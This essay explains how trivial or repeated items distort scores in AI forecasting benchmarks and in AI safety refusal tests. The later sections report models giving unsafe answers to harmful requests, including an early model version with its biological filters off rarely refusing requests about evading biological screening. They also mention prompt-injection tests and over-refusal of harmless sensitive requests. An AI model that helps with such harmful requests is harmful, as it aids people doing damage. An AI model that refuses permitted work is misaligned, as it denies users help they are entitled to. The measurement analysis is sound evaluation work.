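Metaculus uses the logarithm of p, the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two scores based on it. The Baseline score compares the forecast with chance. For a question with N possible answers, its published values fit the formula

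Baseline = 100 × (1 + ln p / ln N).

Spreading the probability evenly earns 0, and full confidence in the right answer would earn 100. The Peer score compares the forecast with everyone else's:

Peer = 100 × (ln p − the average ln p of the other forecasters).

The Peer scores on any question add up to zero. All three scores are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score on a question by reporting what they believe.

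The scores react very differently to a yes/no question on which everybody agrees:

| Probability everyone gave to the actual outcome | Brier | Baseline | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | +98.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −564 | 0 |

The first row is the closest thing to a trivial item, since Metaculus doesn't accept yes/no forecasts above 99.9%. The last row is a shock that nobody predicted, which serves as an impossible item. Neither affects the Peer score, and neither does a coin toss that everyone puts at 50%. The score depends on how much the forecasters disagree, regardless of how easy or hard the question is.

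### Adding fifty near-certain questions

Suppose forecasters A and B are the only entrants in a tournament with 50 yes/no questions. On each question, A gave 80% to the outcome that happened and B gave 60%. The organiser then adds 50 questions about near-certain events. Both forecasters give each event 99%, and all 50 happen.

| Scores of A and B | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier | 0.040, 0.160 | 0.020, 0.080 |
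| Mean Baseline | 67.8, 26.3 | 83.2, 62.4 |
| Total Baseline | 3,390, 1,315 | 8,318, 6,243 |
| Mean Peer | 28.8, −28.8 | 14.4, −14.4 |
| Total Peer | 1,438, −1,438 | 1,438, −1,438 |

The gap halves in all three averages. In total Baseline the gap is still 2,075 points, but both scores rise by more than 4,900, so B now seems to be doing well. Only total Peer is unchanged. If the organiser had instead asked each original question twice, the averages would have stayed the same and the totals would have doubled.

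Near-certain questions matter more when forecasters disagree slightly about them. If A says 99% and B says 97%, A gains a logarithmic lead of only 2 points when the event happens, but B gains 110 points when it doesn't. A leads B by about 29 points on an ordinary question in the example, so one surprise cancels A's lead from almost four ordinary questions. Under the Brier score, B's gain from the surprise is only a third of A's lead on an ordinary question. Rare surprises on apparently easy questions therefore affect a tournament more under logarithmic scoring than under Brier scoring.

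### Choosing which questions to answer

In most forecasting tournaments, entrants can skip questions, so they can in effect choose their own test items, whereas all systems taking an exam usually get the same ones.

Forecasters can improve their average Brier or Baseline score by picking easy questions. If forecasts of 99% come true 99% of the time, they earn an average of 92 Baseline points each, compared with an average of +13 for yes/no questions across Metaculus in November 2023. Ranking by total Baseline score also favors easy questions, because answering a near-certain question adds about 92 points for almost no work and skipping it adds none.

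The answer to a question can also become nearly certain while the question is still open. On its main site, Metaculus averages each score over the question's lifetime and counts the time before a forecaster's first prediction as zero. Someone who enters 99% for only the last tenth, when the answer is almost settled, earns about 10 Baseline points, which is most of the platform's average score for a full question.

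A mean Peer score creates the reverse incentive. A strong forecaster would do better to skip easy questions, even though answering them is useful to anyone who wants the forecasts. GreeneiBot2, the winning bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, averaged 18.9 Peer points on 288 questions. If it had also answered 100 questions on which all forecasters agreed, its average would have fallen to 14.0. If the other top ten bots had skipped those questions, it would have dropped from first to seventh among the ten when ranked by average.

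Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by total Peer score, so a question on which everyone agrees adds zero to each total, the same as skipping it. Using the total also limits how much a few lucky answers can help. In spring 2026, one bot answered only 51 questions and came 41st, although its average score would have placed it in the top five, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

A forecaster can still try to skip questions on which others are likely to do better. In the tournament of the second quarter of 2025, one bot maker withheld yes/no forecasts whenever the model gave Yes more than 50%, because such forecasts had done badly the season before. In a Metaculus survey afterwards, the bot maker considered this a mistake, since rivals that answered those questions correctly had pulled ahead. This is only one person's account, but skipping a question clearly gives up any gain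 as well as avoiding a loss.

Uneven participation also complicates comparisons between bots and the public. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the platform's Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 who had answered more than 75% of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, in the top 61%. Everyone ahead of the bot was therefore a frequent forecaster, and its high percentile came largely from outranking people who had answered fewer questions.

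Total Peer scores also have a weakness, which is that an easy question can be valuable when some forecasters are careless. If ten forecasters put an event at 99% and it happens, they all get zero. If an eleventh had put it at 1%, that forecaster would lose 460 points and the other ten would gain 46 each, more than twice GreeneiBot2's average. Anyone who had skipped the question would miss those points. In a field of 173 bots, however, one such mistake would give each of the others less than 3 points.

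### Questions that move together

Forecasting questions can be redundant even when they cover different events. If a tournament includes a question for each of ten countries on whether inflation will exceed a threshold, a rise in the oil price could decide most of them at once. Forecasters would then gain or lose points repeatedly for whether they foresaw that one rise.

Metaculus lowers the weight of questions it considers highly correlated with others in the same tournament, and each entrant's total is the weighted sum of its Peer scores. The formula for the value of correlated items in an item response model can guide the choice of weights. If n questions have a correlation of r with one another, giving each a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r) makes the group count for as much as its independent information. Ten exact copies would get 0.1 each, while ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 would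 get 0.18 each and count as 1.8 questions in total. In practice, someone has to estimate the correlation before the answers are known.

Prizes make these weights more important. Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total, and entrants with a negative total get nothing. If many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can gain from exaggerating their forecasts, because a very high total earns a disproportionately large prize, while a very low total earns nothing, just like a slightly negative one. With many independent questions, luck matters less and the incentive to exaggerate mostly disappears. Metaculus therefore describes its method as essentially proper only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

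The weights made little difference in the spring 2026 tournament. Without them, the same ten bots would have led on the qualifying questions, with eighth and tenth place swapped. All the questions that professionals answered had a weight of 1, so the weights did not correct for correlated questions in the comparison between bots and professionals. However, Metaculus drew those questions at random from each week's list, which should have broken up some groups of correlated questions.

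### Bots against professionals

For its comparison with people, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. For yes/no questions it takes the median of the ten. It chooses the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot into the team. The score on each shared question is

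head-to-head = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

using the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome. Numeric questions use the height of the forecast distribution at the true value instead.

| Season | Shared questions | Bots' mean score | 95% interval | Size of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 4.6 |
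| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.7 |

On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means almost 99% as much. The bots scored −11.3, −8.9 and −17.7 in the three earlier seasons, so they showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals before 2026.

Easier questions might explain the change. Padding would reduce the mean, because a question on which the teams agree adds a score of zero. It would affect the t statistic less. That statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the spread of the differences across n questions. The published intervals imply a spread of about 42 points in 2025 and 18 in 2026.

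When a tester adds questions with a difference of zero, the mean and its standard error shrink almost in proportion. However many such questions the tester adds, the statistic can't fall below

t × √(n / (n − 1 + t²)),

which is 4.2 for the 2025 results. Adding about 1,400 questions on which the teams agreed would have reduced the professionals' lead from 20.03 points to 1.25, but t would still have been 4.2 and the lead would still have been clear. The paired t-test is therefore nearly as insensitive to trivial items as McNemar's test.

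Replacing real questions with trivial ones does more damage than adding trivial ones, because it removes evidence. Suppose k of the 99 spring questions had been like those of 2025 and the rest had been trivial, with the teams agreeing on all of them. For small k, the expected t is about 0.43 × √k. It would be as low as about 0.7 only if k were 2 or 3, so about 98% of the questions would have had to be trivial.

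Chance makes this requirement less strict. With 65% trivial questions, the expected t would be about 2.6, and a result of 0.7 would be just within the range of chance. But even that share seems too high for a list that included questions about how many cars Tesla would deliver and what petrol would cost. The spread of 18 points also shows that the teams often disagreed. If trivial questions had simply diluted the 2025 lead to 1.25 points, the expected spread would have been about 11.

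Other changes in the questions are harder to rule out:

- **Question types:** The share of multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type in 2025, fell from 17 of 93 to 9 of 99. Applying the 2025 score for each type to the spring mix gives −18.7 instead of −20.0, so this explains little.
- **The status quo:** Metaculus's own bots have instructions to give extra weight to things staying as they are, so more questions on which nothing happens might help them. But among all yes/no questions for bots, the share that ended in No fell from 80% to 67%.
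- **Numeric formats:** Bots can put all their probability on whole numbers when a question technically allows decimals, which raises their score without better forecasting. Metaculus converts such questions when it notices them, but any that it missed would favour the bots.
- **Subjects and available data:** Questions with good public data may leave less room for human judgment. The published averages don't separate this effect from better bots.

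A bot that stays the same can help distinguish between these explanations. Metaculus entered a bot based on OpenAI's o3 in both seasons, with much the same prompt. On the shared questions, it came 11th in 2025, directly behind the ten professionals, but at least ten other bots finished ahead of it in spring 2026. This suggests that the competition improved, although a bot can also lose places more easily in a larger field. A stronger check would compare the o3 bot's gap to the professionals in both seasons. If that gap also shrank, it would point to a change in the questions.

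The spring result also depends on whether the comparison measures the size of the wins or only counts them. The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, and a simple count of about 63 wins to 36 would have given them a significant lead. But many of the bots' wins were larger, and small wins contributed little under logarithmic scoring. If many of those small wins came from nearly identical forecasts on easy questions, the count would exaggerate the professionals' advantage, as win rates on near-trivial tasks do.

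*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the next season (two-sided p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with either team leading by around 6 points. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, so it isn't stronger evidence that the two teams are equally good.

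Which bots made the team also affected the result. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer, so the professionals would have appeared to win clearly if Metaculus had combined every bot.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and another 250 that software generates from data series such as share prices. When forecasters answer different questions, a raw Brier score favours whoever got the easier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to correct for this.

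For a market question, the adjustment subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so an adjusted score below zero means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose one forecaster has a mean Brier score of 0.05 on questions where the market had 0.04, and another has 0.15 where the market had 0.17. The first has the better raw score, but the adjusted scores are +0.01 and −0.02, so the second ranks higher.

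Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. Subtracting the question effect from the score leaves an estimate of how well the forecaster did. Unlike on market questions, where difficulty depends on a baseline, the estimated difficulty of a dataset question therefore depends on how the other forecasters scored.

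*Beyond Brier* points out that subtracting a fixed amount per question changes the scores but not the ranking if everyone answers the same questions. When forecasters answer different questions, the adjustment removes the main benefit of picking easy ones, but easy questions can still affect the score. On a question that the market has already settled, a forecaster who agrees with the price gets an adjusted score of about zero. Answering many such questions moves a forecaster's average towards the market's, which helps forecasters who are worse than the market and hurts those who are better.

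Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and found that the market price was within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100% on half the questions.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench began to publish its scores as a Brier Index, which is easier to read:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier).

Perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) converts the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 to 70.6 and the best AI systems' 0.103 to 67.9.

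Because of the square root, padding shrinks gaps in the index less than gaps in mean Brier score. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example have index values of 80 and 60 on the original 50 questions. With the 50 near-certain questions added, these rise to 85.8 and 71.7. The gap in mean Brier score halves, while the gap in the index shrinks only from 20 to 14.

The index isn't a proper scoring rule, although Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that it was. On a single question, it equals 100 minus the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points. A forecaster who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening would expect 68 points for forecasting 80% and 80 points for forecasting 100%. After a reader pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and published an addendum explaining why the ranking is unaffected. ForecastBench takes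 the square root after averaging, so the order is the same as with the Brier score.

The new scale changed the date at which AI was estimated to match superforecasters from March to May 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues estimated the date by drawing a straight line through the best AI results. The underlying results were the same on both scales, but the date moved because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

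### The parity finding of July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute announced much earlier success in July 2026. In its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions, which often reward looking up past rates.

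A high p-value means the data don't show a clear difference between the two sides, which is weaker than showing they are equal. Dominus puts the superforecasters' adjusted market score at −0.0173, with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and Cassi's at −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The difference of 0.0047 is small compared with the width of either interval. The institute described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

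Both sides also saw a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus estimates that submitting this price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, close to the 50 for always answering 50%. A market score in the seventies therefore reflects a modest improvement on the supplied price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

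### Different questions for people and machines

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the comparison in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. It pointed out that the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer entirely different ones. The claim of parity therefore depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. On market questions, the human result comes from 57 resolved questions in one round, whereas AI entries have answered up to 3,076 across 33 rounds.

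Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that forecasters look better relative to the market on harder questions. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10 from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. The average adjusted score differs by 0.035 between the questions with the most and least certain prices, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

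The human questions don't benefit much from this. Dominus reweighted the results to match their mix of prices, using forecasters who were at least about as good as the market, and the expected adjusted score changed by only 0.0006. That is decent evidence against an unfair mix of easy and hard questions, but it doesn't show that markets were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate, newer AI systems face a tougher baseline than the superforecasters did, and if less accurate, an easier one.

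The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time. Simulations that Dominus cites provide some support for the adjustment. In them, rankings by difficulty-adjusted Brier score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But simulations can only test the kinds of difference between question sets that their designers included.

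The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that another one-off round would "merely reset the clock". It also noted that professionals had led the bots by a large margin in Metaculus's tournaments. That was a fair argument in July, but in September Metaculus published the spring result, which was much closer. The professional and bot teams answered the same questions, so their near-tie supports approximate parity without relying on ForecastBench's adjustment.

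### An index with a moving anchor

Dominus raises a separate problem with comparing ForecastBench scores from different dates. An adjusted Brier score can be negative, and a negative number has no ordinary square root. The benchmark therefore adds an anchor, C, before it calculates the index for market questions:

published index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

C is the market's average Brier score over the question pool, so it changes as new questions resolve. It rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 between April and August 2026. Over the same period, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they had made their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173.

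The drift can't change the ranking on any day, because everyone has the same anchor. Cassi's rise above the superforecasters therefore needs another explanation, such as an improvement in its adjusted score. But a reader who compares the human score from April with an AI score from August would see a human decline that never happened. Publishing the adjusted scores next to the index, as Dominus recommends, would prevent this mistake.

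Together, the anchor and the different question sets can also let trivial items reverse the order of Cassi and the superforecasters. Suppose the pool of market questions doubled, and all the new questions were so close to settled that both the market and Cassi had almost no error on them. C would halve to 0.038. Cassi's average advantage over the market would also halve, from 0.022 to 0.011, because Cassi would have answered the new questions. The superforecasters would not have answered them, so they would keep their full advantage of 0.0173.

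| Market questions | Anchor C | Cassi's index | Superforecasters' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool in August 2026 | 0.077 | 76.6 | 75.6 |
| Pool doubled with settled questions | 0.038 | 83.4 | 85.4 |

The superforecasters would regain first place without making any new forecasts. If both sides had answered all the questions, the padding would have reduced both advantages by the same proportion and left Cassi ahead. A new human round would prevent such a change in ranking only in comparisons restricted to the questions that both sides answer. Once AI systems moved on to later rounds, the mix of questions could again affect who came first. Metaculus avoids this by bringing the professionals back each season.

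## Refusal tests: violation rates in system cards and in AILuminate

In safety testing, the equivalent of a settled forecasting question is a request so plainly harmful that every model declines it. A refusal test sends a model a list of harmful requests, and a grader, usually another AI model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The violation rate is the share of unsafe answers. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They often give the share of safe answers instead, so a violation rate of 0.3% appears as a score of 99.7%.

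OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts an answer as safe if neither the text nor the model's actions break the company's policies, so a model can pass without refusing the whole request if it helps only with the harmless part. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters that surround the model in its products, so customers should see fewer violations than the reported rates suggest.

### Three failures in a thousand

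Suppose a model gives 3 unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests, a violation rate of 0.3%. If the tester then adds 2,000 requests that every model refuses, the rate falls to 0.1%, even though the model still gives the same 3 unsafe answers.

The padding also makes the result look more precise. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87% for the original pool and from 0.02% to 0.29% for the padded one. The second interval excludes the original estimate of 0.3%, although the model's behavior has not changed.

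Comparisons between models are less affected. If a second model gives 12 unsafe answers, its rate falls from 1.2% to 0.4%, but it still fails four times as often as the first. Error ratios on MMLU also stay the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.78% of violating requests, which leaves about 2 failures in 1,000. When failures are this rare, only a very large test can show that one model is safer than another. If the true violation rates are 0.2% and 0.3% and the results are independent, a tester needs about 39,000 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

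Small changes in low violation rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models. On 10,000 requests, a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% would mean 30 such answers instead of 20, which could reflect either a real decline in safety or chance.

A model could also reach a violation rate of zero by refusing everything, so developers test models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of these, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1. The refused prompts were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. This refusal rate is as easy to dilute as the violation rate. For example, adding requests for cake recipes would lower it without making the model more helpful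 to a security researcher.

### From saturated sets to harder ones

OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests is no longer useful for tracking progress. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, OpenAI said recent models were close to perfect on the set and that it would soon stop publishing the results. It had made a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses. The GPT-5 card included results on both sets. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, reports only the harder set for these categories. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all the safety evaluations.

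OpenAI warns that error rates on the harder set don't represent average traffic. The near-perfect scores on the old set didn't either, because OpenAI had not sampled that set from traffic. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of blatant requests and 10% of ambiguous ones. It can look almost flawless or rather unsafe, depending on the tester's mix of requests. Its violation rate is 0.3% if ambiguous requests make up 1% of the test set, and 5.1% if they make up half.

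In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI kept StrongReject but removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Almost all the removed examples were trivial, so the ratios between models' violation rates barely change, but the test can no longer show whether a later model gets worse on them.

On the filtered set, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated the Instant result and found that some of the errors were the grader's. Such errors have a larger effect on the score after filtering because fewer correct results remain.

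Harder sets can also saturate quickly. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which outside content contains instructions meant to hijack an agent, because recent models had saturated them. On one of the newer tests, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On the other, which OpenAI already calls saturated, the score reached 99.99%.

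Anthropic has also been replacing items. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests of the model's safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with changing forms of misuse, and found the model's overall performance comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. When a developer changes the pool like this, it has to run the older model on the new items too for the scores to be comparable. OpenAI cautions readers against comparing scores across its cards because its policies, graders and datasets all change over time.

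### A pool made of one model's failures

Collecting hard cases from the failures of existing models removes trivial items, but it also favours newer models. Suppose an old model and a new one each give unsafe answers to 1% of 10,000 requests, but fail on mostly different requests. The tester gives both models the 100 requests that the old model failed. If the old model repeats its failures, it scores 0% for safety and the new model scores about 99%, even though the two are equally safe on the full set.

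The bias is smaller if the failures are occasional slips. An old model with a 1% chance of failing each request would fail only about one of the 100 on a second try, and the gap would disappear. Real failures are probably a mix of slips and lasting weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much of a new model's lead comes from the selection.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem for one of its tests, a fixed set of adversarial prompts that it created to defeat earlier models. It expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra. Half of the prompts come from a source that OpenAI didn't use to train GPT-6 Astra. This helps show that the model's improvement extends to unfamiliar prompts, but the comparison with the older models is still unfair.

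A tester could remove most of the bias by collecting failures from both models. In the example, that gives about 200 requests, of which each model fails about half. Sampling new difficult conversations without looking at any model's answers would also work, but would take more prompts to find as many failures.

### AILuminate's five grades

Outside testers can apply one standard to every company's models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed tests for AI hardware, published version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and self-harm, and the official test uses about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps secret. The results use a scale with five grades:

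| Grade | Condition on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's rate |

The lower four grades compare a model's violation rate with that of a reference system, while the top grade has an absolute threshold, so padding affects them differently. Suppose the model with 3 violations in 1,000 prompts is tested alongside a reference system with 12. Its rate is a quarter of the reference rate, so it gets "Very good". Adding 2,000 prompts that both systems handle safely lowers the rates to 0.1% and 0.4%, and the ratio is still a quarter. But the model's rate is now exactly at the threshold for "Excellent", and one more trivial prompt would bring it below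 the threshold and raise its grade.

MLCommons chooses the prompts and hides the official ones, so a developer can't raise its own grade by adding easy prompts. But the threshold for "Excellent" is fixed, so that grade would become easier to get if a new version of the benchmark contained a larger share of blatant requests. The requirements for the other grades would adjust because they are set relative to a reference system.

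A threshold of 0.1% is also statistically demanding. To meet it, a system can have at most 11 violations on 12,000 prompts, and none on a single hazard with 1,000 prompts. A system whose true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, would have at least one violation on those 1,000 prompts 39% of the time. Even a perfect result on 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, so it takes about 3,000 safe answers in a row to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

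Adding prompts that both systems handle safely leaves the ratio of their violation rates unchanged only if the grader makes no mistakes on those prompts. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly flags one safe answer in every 1,000. In the original pool, the model would have about 4 recorded violations and the reference 13, a ratio of 0.31. With 20,000 more prompts that both systems handle safely, the grader would add about 20 false violations to each. The ratio would rise to 24/33, or 0.73, and the model would drop from "Very good" to "Good". Having people check the flagged answers would fix most of this, and it would take little work because there are few of them.

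### Choosing and replacing the reference

For version 1.0, MLCommons based its reference on openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A tester can keep the files of such models and run them again on any new set of prompts. This may not be possible with a model available only through a company's service, because the company can change or withdraw it.

The choice of reference matters because adding prompts can change the ratio unless both systems handle them safely. Suppose a system has 6 violations and the reference has 10, so the ratio is 0.6 and the grade is "Good". If the tester adds three copies of a prompt that only the reference fails, the ratio falls to 6/13, or 0.46, and the grade rises to "Very good". Any topic on which the reference is unusually weak makes all the other systems look safer.

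A reference also becomes outdated as newer systems get safer. If the reference has a violation rate of 2%, systems with rates of 0.15%, 0.3% and 0.9% all get "Very good", although the last fails six times as often as the first. Like scores on a saturated exam, the grades then no longer distinguish the best systems. A newer, safer reference would separate these systems again, but it would also lower the grades of systems that hadn't changed. For example, a system with a rate of 0.8% is "Very good" against a reference with 2%, "Good" against one with 0.6% and "Poor" against one with 0.25%.

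A very safe reference also makes the grades unstable, because they then depend on ratios between small counts. If a reference has 4 violations on average, it will have 7 or more in 11% of test runs and 0 or 1 in another 9%. A system with 3 violations would get "Very good" in the first case and "Fair" or worse in the second. Averaging the reference's violations over many runs, or testing it on more prompts of the same kind, would make the grades more stable. Publishing the violation rates next to the grades would let readers recalculate old grades when the reference changes.

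### The same request many times

The practitioners who found BeaverTails and AdvBench repetitive were giving personal impressions, but Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) gave a count for AdvBench. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, they noted that 24 of its 520 harmful requests were for bomb-making instructions. They picked 50 varied requests by hand for their own tests.

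*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that ten existing datasets covered topics unevenly, with more than three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. In response, the paper introduced a balanced test of 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics.

How much balancing changes a score depends on where the model fails. Suppose a pool has three requests about fraud for every one about self-harm, and a model fails on 1% of the fraud requests and 9% of the self-harm requests. Its overall violation rate is 3%. With equal numbers of each request, the rate rises to 5%. A model with those failure rates swapped would go from 7% to 5%, so the two models would tie. Balancing also involves a judgment about importance, because whoever lists the topics decides that each matters equally.

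Duplicates widen the margin of error even when they don't change the violation rate. If 1,000 requests consist of 100 ideas with ten wordings each, and results for wordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, the test contains as much information as about 180 independent requests. If a model passes all 1,000, we can conclude only that its violation rate is probably below 1.6%, whereas the usual formula would give a limit of 0.3%.

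Rewordings are useful because a model may refuse one version of a request and answer another. A test can detect this inconsistency and still count each idea once by giving credit for a group of variants only if the model handles all of them safely, as in Humanity's First Exam.

### Counts, severity and the worst category

A tester who distrusts averages has several other options. To compare them, suppose the 1,000 requests come from ten categories of 100 each. Two of the model's three failures are mild and fall in the same category, and the third is severe and falls in another. A mild failure loses 1 point and a severe one loses 10. The reference system has 12 failures elsewhere.

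| Score | Original pool | 2,000 refused requests added evenly | Nine copies of the severe case added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Violation rate | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Ratio to the reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total severity | 12 | 12 | 102 |
| Severity per 1,000 requests | 12 | 4 | 101 |
| Rate in the worst category | 2% | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| At least one failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

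The last column assumes that the model fails on every copy and the reference on none.

Adding trivial requests doesn't change violation counts and totals, but adding requests that the model might fail can raise them. A developer who searches twice as hard for problems will usually report more of them, so raw counts are a poor basis for comparing companies. They work better for comparing two versions of a model on the same test.

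Severity weights distinguish a rude joke from working instructions for a weapon, which a plain violation rate counts equally. For its longer adversarial conversations, OpenAI scores answers by whether they could meaningfully help someone do harm. But padding a test with trivial items lowers the average severity just as it lowers the violation rate, and people can disagree about the weights. Eleven mild failures score worse than one severe failure if the severe one counts 10 times as much as a mild one, but not if it counts 100 times as much.

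Adding easy requests to other categories doesn't lower the violation rate in the worst category, so even a hundred thousand of them about privacy can't hide a failure on biological weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of a concentrated failure. With the system's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. If 50 such requests had been part of a general pool of 5,000, a model that failed all of them and nothing else would have had a violation rate of only 1%.

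Padding the worst category still improves the score, as the third column of the table shows. Small categories also produce false alarms. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 1% in each of 12 categories. With 100 requests per category, there is a 63% chance that at least one category will show a rate of 3% or more. With 1,000 requests per category, even a rate of 2% would be rare. A company that splits its test into many narrow categories will therefore tend to report a higher maximum violation rate than one with a few broad categories.

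### At least one failure

The strictest rule counts a model as safe for a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI uses this rule for the longer adversarial conversations in the GPT-6 Astra card.

Requests that a model always refuses have no effect on this score. But if a model has even a small chance p of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure is

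1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a violation, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Those attempts can all be copies of one request, so copies can affect a worst-case score.

The effect depends on how the model's 1% failure rate is spread across requests. If the model always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others, 100 copies of a randomly chosen request give a 1% chance of at least one failure. If one request in ten has a 10% chance of failure and the rest have none, 100 copies give about a 10% chance. The 63% figure assumes that every request has the same 1% risk. A tester can find out which case is closest by running each request several times.

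Worst-case scores are useful for separating models with similar average scores. If two models succeed on 99% and 99.5% of single attempts, their chances of succeeding on all of 100 independent attempts are 37% and 61%. Over 1,000 attempts, both chances fall below 1%, and the test becomes in effect impossible for both models. OpenAI plots the success rate for a range of attempt counts so that it doesn't have to pick one. Results from different companies are comparable only if they use the same number of attempts.

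### When ordinary requests belong in the average

Trivial requests count as padding only if they misrepresent what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, one in 1,000 includes a harmful request, and the model answers 2% of those unsafely. That makes 200 unsafe answers a day, or 0.002% of all conversations. For a school or business that wants to know how often its users will encounter an unsafe answer, 0.002% is a better guide than 2%, which leaves out the ordinary conversations and so overstates the rate by a factor of 1,000.

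The average is less suitable for measuring total harm. If the chatbot gains another 10 million harmless conversations a day, the rate halves to 0.001%, but the chatbot still gives 200 unsafe answers. A regulator concerned with the people affected by those answers would need the count as well.

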